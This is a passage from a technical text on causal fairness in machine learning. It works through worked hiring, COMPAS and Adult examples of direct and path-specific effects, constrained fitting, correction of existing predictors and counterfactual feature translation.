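Leaving out A does not remove an effect through the mediator. If switching A from 0 to 1 raises M by v on average, the indirect effect is v × w₂. Leaving out A does not change v, and it may increase w₂. In the hiring example, a certificate raises the offer rate by 0.30 for either sex. When sex is left out, the coefficient of the certificate rises to 0.32, because certificate holders are more often men and the coefficient now includes part of the effect of the firm's preference for men. The indirect effect in the predictions therefore rises from 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 to 0.2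 × 0.32 = 0.064. For someone who considers the certificate irrelevant to the work, both paths are unfair, and leaving out sex removes the direct one but strengthens the indirect one.

Logistic regression, which models the log odds, allows a similar shortcut for yes-or-no outcomes. If A has coefficient θ and does not interact with M, the direct effect, expressed as an odds ratio, is approximately exp(θ). The approximation works best when the outcome is rare.

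### Making the unfair effect a coefficient

With interactions, the coefficient of A is no longer the direct effect. Take the altered hiring table, in which men with a certificate get offers at a rate of 0.8. The regression is

E[Y | A, M] = 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.3M + 0.2AM

The direct effect is still 0.18, and setting the coefficient of A to zero would leave 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of it in the interaction.

In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser called it an open problem to rewrite the likelihood so that the unfair effect is always one of its parameters. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* solved this for any identified set of unfair paths that includes the direct arrow. For the direct effect alone, the method works as follows:

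1. Separate out the part of the regression that depends on the mediator and background: f(a, m, c) = E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a, M = 0, C = 0].
2. Average it over the background variables, and over the mediator values people have when A = 0: f̄(a) = Σ over m and c of f(a, m, c) × P(m | A = 0, c) × P(c).
3. Rewrite the regression as E[Y | a, m, c] = f(a, m, c) − f̄(a) + w₀ + w₁a.

Under the weights in step 2, the first two terms in step 3 average to zero. The remaining terms, w₀ + w₁a, equal the average of the nested outcome Y(a, M(0)), so w₁ is the natural direct effect.

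In the altered table, f̄ is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for women and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for men. This gives w₀ = 0.32, women's overall offer rate, and w₁ = 0.18. If we set w₁ to zero and keep the other parameters fixed, though a real fit would adjust them too, men's offer rates become 0.12 without a certificate and 0.62 with one. Women's rates are 0.2 and 0.5, so men's rate is 0.08 lower without a certificate and 0.12 higher with one. Weighted by women's certificate rates, these differences average to zero.

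The theorem does not cover cases where only a path through a mediator is unfair. The formula suits continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no ones, because its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1.

Nabi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 5,000 records and a direct effect of 2.19. Ordinary constrained fitting reduced the effect to 0.05, the edge of the allowed range, with a mean squared error of 3.50. The rewritten model reduced it to zero with an error of 3.38. In a second test, the direct path and the paths through one of two mediators were treated as unfair, and the error fell from 2.48 to 1.91.

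### Three estimators of the unfair effect

Without such a rewriting, the constraint needs an estimator g. Nabi and Shpitser discuss three estimators of the direct effect, which rely on different parts of the model.

The plug-in estimator puts fitted models of the outcome and the mediator into the mediation formula and averages the result over the n people in the data.

The weighting estimator uses each person i's recorded outcome yᵢ instead of an outcome model, and needs models of A and M:

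(1/n) × Σ over i of { aᵢ yᵢ rᵢ / P(A = 1 | cᵢ) − (1 − aᵢ) yᵢ / P(A = 0 | cᵢ) }, where rᵢ = P(mᵢ | A = 0, cᵢ) / P(mᵢ | A = 1, cᵢ)

The ratio rᵢ gives more weight to men whose mediator values are typical of women. In the original hiring table, it is 1.5 for men without a certificate and 0.67 for men with one. With these weights, the average of men's outcomes is 0.42, which equals the average of the nested outcome.

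The triply robust estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and uses weighting to correct its errors. Let η(a, c) be the average of E[Y | a, m, c] over the mediator values that people with background c have when A = 0. The estimator is the average over people of

η(1, cᵢ) − η(0, cᵢ)
+ aᵢ rᵢ { yᵢ − E[Y | A = 1, mᵢ, cᵢ] } / P(A = 1 | cᵢ)
+ (1 − aᵢ) { E[Y | A = 1, mᵢ, cᵢ] − η(1, cᵢ) } / P(A = 0 | cᵢ)
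− (1 − aᵢ) { yᵢ − η(0, cᵢ) } / P(A = 0 | cᵢ)

In large samples it gives the right answer if any two of the three models (of A, M and Y) are correct.

### When the outcome model is wrong

A wrong outcome model can make the plug-in estimator miss discrimination. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are young and half are older, and there are no mediators. Half of the young applicants are men, and being a man lowers their chance of an offer by 9 percentage points. Only a tenth of the older applicants are men, and being a man raises their chance by 25 points. On average, the firm favours men by 8 points, which the weighting estimator would find. But a regression on sex and age without an interaction estimates the effect as zero, because it gives more weight to the young applicants, who are evenly split between men and women.

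Nabi and Shpitser warn that this can happen when analysts choose the outcome model for its predictive accuracy. They generated 4,000 records from known equations, in which A was a coin flip. The weighting and triply robust estimators both put the direct effect at 3.01, while the plug-in estimator, with a deliberately wrong outcome model, gave 2.7. They then used that model and the plug-in estimator to constrain the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The fit appeared to succeed, but the triply robust estimator gave 3.07 when they used the constrained coefficients in it. (The paper calls the effect a ratio, but the equations and the limits fit a difference in means.) They concluded that analysts should use the weighting or triply robust estimator in the constraint.

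The figure of 3.07 estimates the effect of A on the recorded outcomes, not on the new predictor's scores. The triply robust formula contains those outcomes, so if the models of A and M are right, it estimates this effect whatever outcome model is put into it. The published equations imply a true effect of about 3.06. This is discrimination in the records, which no change to the predictor can remove. One can estimate A's effect on the new predictor's scores by putting the predictor itself into the plug-in formula, which then requires a correct model of the mediator but not of the outcome.

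In 2024, Nabi and Benkeser tested corrected predictors on simulated data with an unfair effect of about 0.96, using an outcome model that left out an interaction. In large samples, predictors corrected with the plug-in estimator had almost no unfair effect, although their error was higher than it could have been. Predictors corrected with the weighting estimator kept some unfair effect, and those corrected with the triply robust estimator seemed to as well. The choice of estimator therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to measure discrimination in past outcomes or limit it in new predictions.

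Constraining the likelihood with the weighting estimator has another problem. The estimator contains no outcome model, so the fit can meet the limits only by changing the models of A and M. In the hiring example, the weighting formula gives zero if the fitted proportion of men among applicants is 57% instead of 50%. The firm's offer rates have not changed, and the direct effect in the supposedly fair distribution is still 0.10.

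The same example contradicts a theorem in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, which states that constraining the models of A and M is enough to remove the unfair effects, whatever process generates the outcomes. If men's offer rate is 10 points higher at every value of the mediator, the direct effect is 0.10 under any model of A and M. Predictors built this way can still treat men and women alike, but only because they average over sex and the mediator when scoring people.

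### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Nabi and Shpitser applied constrained fitting to two real datasets, with the unfair effect limited to an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Reoffending within two years | Income above $50,000 |
| Unfair paths | Direct effect of race | Direct effect of sex, and paths through marital status |
| Unfair odds ratio before the constraint | 1.3 | 3.16 |
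| Accuracy, unconstrained | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy, constrained | 66.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy, sensitive attribute dropped | 64.0% | 82% |

For COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser used Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The method randomly draws sets of trees from those that fit the data well, and they modified it to reject any draw that broke the limits. The constrained predictor was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained one, but 2.4 points more accurate than a predictor without race. A predictor without race also has no direct effect of race, so the constraint's advantage over leaving race out is accuracy rather than fairness. They give no margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable such small differences are.

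For Adult, dropping sex cost no accuracy but left much of the unfair effect in place. They modelled income with a logistic regression and the mediators with linear ones. The logarithm of the unfair odds ratio is then a sum with one term for each unfair path, and each term is the product of the coefficients along its path:

(sex → income)
+ (sex → marital status) × (marital status → income)
+ (sex → marital status) × (marital status → education) × (education → income)
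+ similar terms for paths through occupation, working hours and type of employer

Dropping sex from the income regression removes only the first term.

The fall in accuracy from 82% to 72% overstates the effect of the fairness constraint, because some of the loss comes from discarding information. The unconstrained predictor used every feature, while the constrained one used only sex, age and nationality, and averaged over marital status, education and work. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a predictor that assigned everyone a low income would be more accurate than the constrained one. The doubts about identification in this dataset also apply to the odds ratio of 3.16 and to the claim that the constraint removed the effect.

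### Correcting an existing predictor

A later method avoids constrained likelihoods altogether. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, minimise the prediction error plus a multiple λ of the unfair effect, and choose λ so that the effect is zero. If the error is the mean squared error, the solution is a simple correction of the best unconstrained predictor:

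fair prediction = unconstrained prediction − Θ × D(z) / σ²

Here Θ is the unfair effect in the unconstrained predictions. D(z) measures how strongly the predictions for people with features z influence that effect, and σ² is the average of D(z)². For the direct effect,

D = P(m | A = 0, c) / { P(A = 1 | c) × P(m | A = 1, c) } for people with A = 1
D = −1 / P(A = 0 | c) for people with A = 0

Any machine-learning method can estimate these quantities. Nabi and Benkeser derived the same kind of correction for other sets of unfair paths and showed that the mean squared change in the predictions is Θ²/σ². The correction increases the mean squared error by the same amount.

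In the original hiring table, Θ is 0.10 and σ² is 4.33:

| | D | Correction | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a certificate | −2 | +0.046 | 0.246 |
| Women with a certificate | −2 | +0.046 | 0.546 |
| Men without a certificate | 3 | −0.069 | 0.231 |
| Men with a certificate | 1.33 | −0.031 | 0.569 |

The mean squared error rises by 0.01 / 4.33 = 0.0023. Ignoring sex would have raised it by 0.0024.

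Men without a certificate lose more than twice as much as men with one. The direct effect uses women's certificate rates, and most women have no certificate, so changing the predictions for men without one reduces the effect more. Nabi and Benkeser point out that the statistically best correction can place most of the burden on a small group, and suggest that in some settings it may be better to require fairness within groups.

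A correction that balances differences between groups also depends on who applies. In this example, if the share of women with a certificate rose to 60%, the direct effect of the corrected predictor would rise from zero to about 0.008 in men's favour. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues likewise warn that a fair predictor may become unfair when the population changes.

The method was applied to COMPAS, with 100 random splits into training and test data. The direct effect of race on reoffending was 4.4 percentage points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2 if around half of defendants reoffend. The corrected predictors had no direct effect of race and a higher AUC than a predictor fitted by constrained maximum likelihood.

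### What does accuracy mean when the labels are biased?

All these accuracy figures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, or labels. If the labels result from discrimination, a predictor gains accuracy by reproducing it, so some loss of accuracy is a sign that the correction is working. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* calls the disparities that past practices have left in historical data "retrospective bias".

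In the hiring example, the labels are the firm's past offers, and the correction adds 0.0023 to the mean squared error. If we could instead test both predictors on offers from a firm whose offer rates equal the fair predictions in the table, the corrected predictor would be the best possible one, and the original would have the extra error of 0.0023.

Nobody has labels from a fair world, and the method does not show what they would be. It finds the fair distribution closest to the records, which in this example means raising women's offer rates and lowering men's. A firm that stopped discriminating might instead keep men's rates as they are and raise women's to match. Measured against that firm's offers, the original predictor's extra error would be 0.0050 and the corrected predictor's would be 0.0027, so the correction would reduce the extra error in this case too, but not eliminate it.

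Small differences in accuracy may also depend on a few biased labels. On COMPAS, the unconstrained predictor was 1.4 points more accurate than the constrained one. If 0.7% of the labels were wrong, all in cases where only the unconstrained predictor matches the label, correcting them would make the two equally accurate. On Adult, 5% of the labels would have to be wrong in this way.

Some labels record an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, rather than a decision that may have been discriminatory, such as whether an employer hired an applicant. If discrimination elsewhere has left one group poorer and therefore more likely to default, the repayment labels can be correct even though their cause is unjust. A predictor that removes this effect will underestimate some borrowers' risk of default, and the lender will lose money. COMPAS labels fall between these two kinds because they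 record reoffending only when the authorities detect it. Differences in policing may account for some of the direct effect of race, but the dataset does not show how much.

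## How should someone drawn from the unfair distribution be scored?

An employer that fits a model to the fair-world distribution p* still receives applicants from the observed distribution p. The fitting limits the unfair effect in p*, but whether the limit also holds for these applicants depends on how the employer uses their features.

### Why the guarantee may not carry over

Nabi and Shpitser compare the problem to covariate shift, a standard difficulty in machine learning in which the mix of inputs a model is used on differs from the mix in its training data. In the earlier model, men scored 0.08 lower than women among applicants without a trade certificate and 0.12 higher among those with one. These differences cancelled out because 40% of women held a certificate. If 50% of the women who actually apply hold one, the direct effect becomes 0.5 × (−0.08) + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.02 in men's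 favour.

If a model gave men and women with the same features the same score, sex would have no direct effect on the score, regardless of who applied. The mismatch between the distributions does harm when a model is fair only because score differences favoring men with some features cancel out differences favoring women with others.

Nabi and Shpitser accuse Zhang, Wu and Wu of ignoring this. Zhang and colleagues repaired the training data, then applied the resulting predictors to new people's data without repairing it. Since those people come from the unfair distribution, Nabi and Shpitser write, "no guarantees about discrimination when classifying new samples can be made".

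The conclusion is right, but covariate shift probably isn't the reason here, because Zhang and colleagues change only the decision probabilities, so the features in their repaired data have the same distribution as those of real applicants. Their four classifiers still broke the limit on census data. A classifier can do this by turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. If men have a 51% chance of a job in the repaired data and women have a 49% chance, the effect of sex is only 0.02, but a classifier that accepts everyone with a chance above 50% will accept every man and no woman.

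Prediction error can also cause a fairness constraint to fail, even when fairness is not defined causally. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies decisions that satisfy demographic parity when measured with a model's predicted outcomes. On real income data, about a third of the original disparity remained when measured with true outcomes, although the constraint seemed to have removed it.

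### Averaging out

Nabi and Shpitser's answer is to use only the features that mean the same in both worlds:

1. Split the features into a group K, whose distribution is the same in p and p*, and the remaining features R.
2. Keep the applicant's recorded values of K. As far as these features go, the applicant could equally well have come from the fair world.
3. Ignore the recorded values of R. Consider instead every value that R could take, weighted by how common it is in the fair world among people with the same K.
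4. Average the fair model's predictions using these weights.

The score is therefore

E*[Y | K = k] = Σ over r of E*[Y | k, r] × p*(r | k)

where the star marks quantities from the fair-world distribution. They average because nothing in the data says which value of R a particular applicant would have had in the fair world. They accept that this discards information, and call the loss unavoidable, since using information as effectively as possible is what produces the discrimination.

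The estimator of the unfair effect determines the split. The constraint can change any model in the estimator, so a feature belongs in K only if the estimator does not model it. None of the usual estimators models the background variables C, so the score always keeps them.

In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues tested four estimators on 5,000 artificial records, a fifth of which had missing outcomes. The "mixed" estimator combines a model of the sensitive attribute with a model of the outcome. The divergence in the table measures how far the fair distribution is from the observed one.

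| Estimator | Models it uses | Features kept | Divergence | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | A, M, C | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in | M, Y | A, C | 0.395 | 3.46 |
| Mixed | A, Y | M, C | 0.240 | 2.80 |
| Weighting | A, M | C | 0.101 | 5.01 |
| Triply robust | A, M, Y | C | 0.082 | 4.87 |

The triply robust estimator gives the fair distribution closest to the observed one because it lets every model change, but the score can use only the background variables. Most of the extra error comes from the lost features rather than from the fairness constraint. Under the published equations for the data, the best unconstrained predictor would have an error of about 3.0 using A and C, and about 2.7 using M and C. Under the same equations, no predictor using C alone can get below about 5.9, so the last two errors in the table do not fit the description of the experiment.

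The mixed estimator also does not strictly follow the rule. Changing the model of A makes the distribution of the mediator M slightly different in the two worlds, even though the model of M given A stays fixed.

### A qualified woman below an unqualified man

Suppose a fair hiring model gives a mean outcome of 0.25 to unqualified applicants and 0.55 to qualified ones, regardless of sex. Half the applicants are women, and 40% of women and 60% of men are qualified. The plug-in estimator scores applicants by sex alone, averaging over qualification within each sex. Every woman gets 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.37, and every man gets 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.43. Every unqualified man therefore scores higher than every qualified woman.

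If the other estimators led to the same fair model, they would produce different scores from it:

| Feature kept | Unqualified woman | Qualified woman | Unqualified man | Qualified man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qualification | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The scores that keep sex are hard to defend as fair. In the fair model, sex had no direct effect, only an indirect effect of 0.06 through qualification, which the analyst had accepted. Averaging out qualification has turned this into a direct effect, so qualification no longer influences the score, but changing the sex on an application changes it by 0.06. The scores also fail the test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, since a man gets a higher score than a woman with the same qualification.

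If the training course unfairly turned women away, an employer should hesitate to rely on the qualification. The path through the qualification is then unfair, and the fair-world distribution has to account for it. Giving every woman the women's average passes on the effect of the course's past admissions policy, even to women who got in.

The gain in accuracy hardly justifies keeping sex either. Compared with using the fair model's own predictions, giving everyone a score of 0.40 raises the mean squared error by 0.0225, and scoring by sex alone raises it by 0.0216. The increase is only 4% smaller because sex is a weak predictor of an individual's qualification.

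The construction firm example in Nabi and Shpitser's original paper has the same difficulty. They consider a strength test a reasonable requirement for the work, but their estimator contains a model of the test result, so it scores new applicants only on sex and background. A woman who easily passes the test gets the same score as a woman with the same background who fails it.

The analyst can sometimes avoid this loss by letting only the outcome model change. Every feature then has the same distribution in both worlds, so the score can use all of them. The resulting distribution may be further from p, but in the hiring example that seems a small drawback. The fair distribution is meant for scoring applicants, and an employer gains little from one that is closer to the records if it has to ignore most of each application.

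### Averaging or drawing at random

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, by Nabi and colleagues, extends the method from predictions to decisions, such as whether a child-abuse hotline should send a caseworker. Because new calls come from the unfair distribution, the policy must not use a family's recorded race or recorded mediators. The agency can average over them or replace them with values drawn at random from the fair-world distribution for families with the same background. With random draws, two families with identical records could get different decisions by chance.

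In a simulation with two successive decisions, two methods for finding the best policy achieved average outcomes of 7.2 and 7.6 without fairness constraints, and 6.1 and 6.3 with them. The decisions already in the data averaged 4.8. The experiment does not separate the reduction caused by the constraints from the reduction caused by averaging.

They also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data. Jailing someone before trial counted as a loss of 1, releasing someone who did not reoffend as a gain of 1, and releasing someone who did reoffend as a loss of θ. With θ = 3, it is best to jail anyone whose chance of reoffending is above one half. For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing rates without closing it.

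If this analysis averaged out race and prior convictions, as the simulation did with the corresponding variables, the policy used only age and gender. Each had two categories, so the policy could distinguish four kinds of defendant. A small increase in θ could then move all defendants of one kind from release to jail, including those with no prior convictions. Any racial gap in the decisions would come from differences in age and gender between racial groups.

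### Treating new outcomes as missing data

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* tries to avoid averaging by including the new applicants when fitting the model. For past applicants the employer has features and outcomes. For new applicants it has only features, so their outcomes are missing data that the model can fill in. Write s = 1 if a person's outcome is on record and s = 0 if it is not. The likelihood of the combined data is

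Π over people i of p(cᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ) × p(yᵢ | cᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ)^sᵢ

The analyst models the features using all applicants, past and new, and models the outcome using only past applicants, whose outcomes are known. The analyst fits both models together by maximising their joint likelihood subject to the limit on the unfair effect, then uses the outcome model to predict a new applicant's outcome from all of their features.

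This batch method must be refitted whenever someone applies, and a person's score can depend on who else is in the batch. It also assumes that, among people with the same features, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself. An employer that records job performance only for the people it hired may violate this assumption, for example if it chose them partly on interviews that are not in the files.

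Including new applicants does not by itself make the constraint easier to satisfy. The hybrid version of the method therefore lets the distribution of background variables change too. Instead of counting every person equally, it gives person i a weight pᵢ. Let h(c) be the direct effect among people with background c. The weights must satisfy

Σ over i of pᵢ = 1 and Σ over i of pᵢ × h(cᵢ) = 0

For a given outcome model, the best weights are pᵢ = 1 / (n × (1 + λh(cᵢ))), where n is the number of people and λ is the number that makes the second sum zero. If the direct effect is positive on average, people with a large positive effect get less weight and people with a negative effect get more.

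In the firm described earlier, being a man lowers a young applicant's chance of an offer by 9 percentage points and raises an older applicant's by 25 points. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average effect is 8 points in men's favour. If the fit changed only the weights, it would give 73.5% of the weight to young applicants and 26.5% to older ones, which brings the average effect to about zero (0.735 × (−0.09) + 0.265 × 0.25 ≈ 0). But the offer rates have not changed, and half of the actual applicants are still older. In practice the hybrid method adjusts the weights and the other models together, so reweighting usually accounts for only part of the reduction in the average effect.

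The same artificial data gave these results:

| Method | Direct effect in the fitted distribution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| Original method, averaging out the mediator | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Hybrid | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Hybrid, with the unfair effect as a coefficient | 0.00 | 1.569 |

In a second experiment, with two mediators and more unfair paths, the error was 2.484 for the original method and 1.131 for the hybrid. Nabi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid method can predict about as well as an unconstrained model.

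### Does the constraint hold for the people who apply?

The direct effects in the last table are for the fitted distribution, which for the hybrid method includes the weights. Actual applicants do not follow this weighted distribution. We can use a later result to check how much this difference matters.

Nabi and Benkeser's formula implies that reducing a direct effect from Θ to θ in the observed distribution raises the mean squared error by at least (Θ − θ)² / σ², where σ² measures how easily changes in the predictions can shift the effect. The published equations for the artificial data give Θ = 2.19 and a σ² of about 5.1, so removing the effect completely would add at least 0.94, for a total error of about 1.9.

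The hybrid method's error is 1.166. If this is an unweighted average over the new applicants, the predictor cannot be free of the direct effect among them. With 0.167 of extra error, the predictor can reduce the effect by at most √(0.167 × 5.1), or about 0.92, so at least 1.27 of the original 2.19 must remain. For the version with an error of 1.569, at least 0.5 must remain.

Much of the hybrid method's accuracy advantage therefore seems to come from meeting an easier constraint. Meeting it shows that the predictor would be fair on average in some nearby population, which is of little use to an applicant from the actual population.

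The original method does not guarantee a score free of a direct effect of sex either. Its score depends on sex and background but not on the mediator, so the direct effect of sex on the score equals the total effect in the fair world, including the part through the mediator. In the hiring example, this is 0.06. So none of the three small effects in the table shows that the scores themselves are free of a direct effect.

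### Minimising error among actual applicants

Nabi and Benkeser look for the predictor with the smallest error in the observed distribution among all predictors whose unfair effect in that distribution is zero. They do not use a fair-world distribution. The error and the constraint both refer to the people who apply, so there is no mismatch between worlds and no feature to average out.

The solution is the correction described earlier, which subtracts a multiple of D(z) from each unconstrained prediction. Nabi and colleagues derive it by adding a penalty to the error. Write f₀(z) for the unconstrained prediction and f(z) for the new one. The unfair effect of f is the average of D(z) × f(z), so the task is to minimise the average of

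(f(z) − f₀(z))² + λ × D(z) × f(z)

For each z, the minimum is at f(z) = f₀(z) − λD(z)/2. The unfair effect of this predictor is Θ − λσ²/2, which is zero if λ = 2Θ/σ².

The analyst can also tolerate an effect of ε, which lowers the extra error from Θ²/σ² to (Θ − ε)²/σ². In the earlier hiring table, where the direct effect was 0.10, tolerating an effect of 0.05 cuts the extra error from 0.0023 to 0.0006.

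For yes-or-no outcomes, the correction can push a predicted probability below 0 or above 1. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, prevents this. The fair prediction then solves

λD(z)f(z)² − (1 + λD(z))f(z) + f₀(z) = 0

Exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1, and a computer can search for the λ that removes the unfair effect. Predictions near 0 or 1 then change less than other predictions with the same D(z).

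### Who pays for the correction?

The best correction changes predictions most where a small change in the error buys a large change in the unfair effect. These are often predictions for people who are unusual in their group. In an example from Nabi and Benkeser, a background variable x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with A = 1 become more common as x rises. The outcome averages 0.5 + 0.2x for people with A = 0 and is 0.75 higher for people with A = 1. The analyst wants to remove the whole effect of A. Their formulas give these predictions:

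| x | Share with A = 1 | A = 0, before | A = 0, after | A = 1, before | A = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.90 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

At x = −2, the few people with A = 1 lose 1.12, while the many with A = 0 gain only 0.15. The corrected predictor favours A = 1 in the middle of the range and A = 0 at both ends, by 0.52. These differences average to zero, so the predictor satisfies the constraint, but it still treats people with the same background differently because of A.

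Nabi and Benkeser remark that the scarcity of such people, which normally makes causal effects hard to estimate, means that this kind of fairness barely changes most predictions, though it changes a few dramatically. They advise checking which groups the correction disadvantages.

In their example, requiring fairness at each value of x, rather than only on average, would increase the error very little. The best average correction adds 0.100 to the mean squared error. Predicting the average outcome at each x for everyone with that x adds 0.107. A cruder remedy, predicting for everyone as though they had A = 0, adds 0.281. An analyst who considered only the crude remedy might decide that equal treatment adds too much error and choose the average correction instead.

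The burden can also depend on which group serves as the baseline. The appendix to Nabi and Benkeser's paper covers cases where the direct path is fair and only a path through a mediator is unfair. With women as the baseline, the indirect effect compares women's outcomes under their own certificate rates with their outcomes under men's rates. It involves no predictions for men, so the correction doesn't change them.

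In the original hiring table, women's offer rates were 0.2 without a certificate and 0.5 with one. The correction replaces both with 0.32. Men keep their rates of 0.3 and 0.6, so a certificate still doubles a man's score but no longer affects a woman's. With men as the baseline, the correction would give every man 0.48 and leave women's predictions unchanged. The general method allows several constraints, so an analyst could impose both, and certificates would then not affect anyone's score.

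### Recent variants

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It first trains a network for accuracy alone, then continues training it with a penalty on the effects along disallowed paths.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) minimises error under a form of counterfactual fairness. In its example about students' grades, it ranks each student among those in the same group with the same value of v, which represents intrinsic ability. The fair prediction is the average, across groups, of the grades at that rank. Two students with the same v and the same rank within their own groups therefore get the same prediction.

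Unlike averaging out, this preserves differences between members of the same group. In the hiring example, a highly ranked woman would keep her advantage over other women instead of receiving the women's average. But her prediction would match the one she would get as a man only if she would hold the same rank among men. Data cannot confirm that she would, as the start-up example showed: a woman who performed above the women's average might, as a man, have performed below the men's average.

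## Can a person's features be translated into their fair-world values?

Averaging out the features that discrimination may have affected discards the information in them, including real differences between individual women. The alternative is to correct those features, so that an employer scores a woman on the test result or experience she would have had in a fair world. This requires her individual fair-world values, which data on men and women as groups do not provide.

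### Two translations of the same scores

Suppose two women score 50 and 70 on a test, two men score 60 and 80, and the whole difference between the groups is unfair. We could translate the women's scores into men's by raising 50 to 60 and 70 to 80, or by changing 50 to 80 and 70 to 60. Either way, the women's translated scores are 60 and 80, like the men's. This is the problem with individual effects described earlier, and more test scores would not show which translation is right.

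Assuming that scores depend on a single hidden trait is not enough to translate them into fair-world values either. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) considers a feature that always rises or always falls with one hidden trait, given a person's background and sex. If a woman scores higher than a share q of women, she would as a man score higher than either a share q or a share 1 − q of men. The share is 1 − q if the trait raises women's scores and lowers men's. Her two possible scores as a man are close only when scores vary little within each sex.

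### Keeping a person's rank

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, assume that people keep their rank. A woman who does better than 60% of women would, as a man, do better than 60% of men. In their example, sex affects education and salary, and a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. For a new female applicant, the procedure is:

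1. Find her rank in education among women, and replace her education with the level at the same rank among men.
2. Find the rank of her salary among women with her actual education. Replace it with the salary at that rank among men who have her translated education.
3. Predict repayment from the translated values.

Features that the analyst considers fair keep their recorded values. If the analyst translates the other features but trains on the original outcomes, a fair feature that differs between the sexes can act as a proxy for sex, even if that feature has no influence on the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore train on translated outcomes. An analyst can instead train on the original data and translate only the features of new people.

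They also translated the COMPAS records of several non-white men aged 30, with white defendants as the baseline. A man with 17 prior offences and no juvenile record ended up with 13 prior offences. Another man, with 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies, ended up with 11 and no juvenile felonies, so he went from having more prior offences than the first man to having fewer. This is probably because the method compares him with other people who had juvenile felonies, among whom 20 prior offences is less unusual.

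Even if the rank assumption is false, translated features have the same distribution in both groups, so predictions satisfy demographic parity as long as the analyst treats no affected feature as fair. This requires a correct causal graph in which nothing causes the sensitive attribute and there are no hidden confounders. But the method no longer guarantees correct values for individuals. If ranks reverse, it scores the woman with 50 as a man with 60, when she would have had 80 as a man.

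One argument for keeping ranks comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. In the test example, the average squared change in scores is 100 if ranks are kept and 500 if they are reversed. For continuous features, keeping ranks always gives the smallest average squared change, but this is not evidence of how people would actually have scored.

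Plečko and Meinshausen also argue that a world in which very successful people lost their high rank would be hard to defend as fair. This argument supports treating people of equal rank equally, whatever would have happened to them. An employer could adopt the rule for that reason without any counterfactual assumption, but then could not say that a woman's score is the one she would have received as a man.

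Yes-or-no features are also difficult to translate, because people with identical records may need different values. In the hiring example, 40% of women and 60% of men hold a trade certificate. To match the men's rate, the translation must give a certificate to at least a third of the women without one. These women have identical records, so Plečko and Meinshausen choose the recipients at random.

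If the employer needs only a probability, it can average the men's offer rates instead. Those rates were 0.3 without a certificate and 0.6 with one, so every woman without a certificate gets ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.4, and every woman with one gets 0.6. Averaging out would have given all of them 0.48. The score now depends on the certificate, but a woman who scores 0.4 would have received either 0.3 or 0.6 as a man.

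The choice of baseline also matters. A model predicts less reoffending when white defendants are the baseline than when Black defendants are, and the random draws affect only the group that the method translates. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest translating everyone in both directions and averaging the two predictions.

### Keeping what the model cannot explain

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects only the unfair part of each feature. It infers the error terms behind a person's record, removes the unfair influences from the equations, and recomputes the features with the same error terms.

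Suppose women score 10 points lower on a course exam because the examiners mark them down, and each exam point leads to 0.2 years of extra experience. Women also have one year less experience for reasons that the analyst accepts as fair. A firm predicts performance as

2 + 0.05 × exam score + 0.5 × years of experience − 0.5 if the applicant is a woman

A woman with 50 exam points and 6 years of experience gets a score of 2 + 2.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 7. Correcting her exam result raises it to 60, and the 10 extra points raise her experience to 8 years, which still includes the fair one-year gap. Without the 0.5 deduction for being a woman, her score is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

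The correction would add 2 points for any other woman too, because 2 is the size of the unfair effect. In a linear model with additive errors, translating each person's features is the same as subtracting the average unfair effect from the prediction. The assumption about individuals is that discrimination takes the same number of points from every woman.

*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) gives the general rule that a predictor needs a corrected version of every feature that the sensitive attribute influences unfairly, even in part. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that preserving a person's individual information in the fair world requires an explicit model of the unobserved randomness behind the corrected features.

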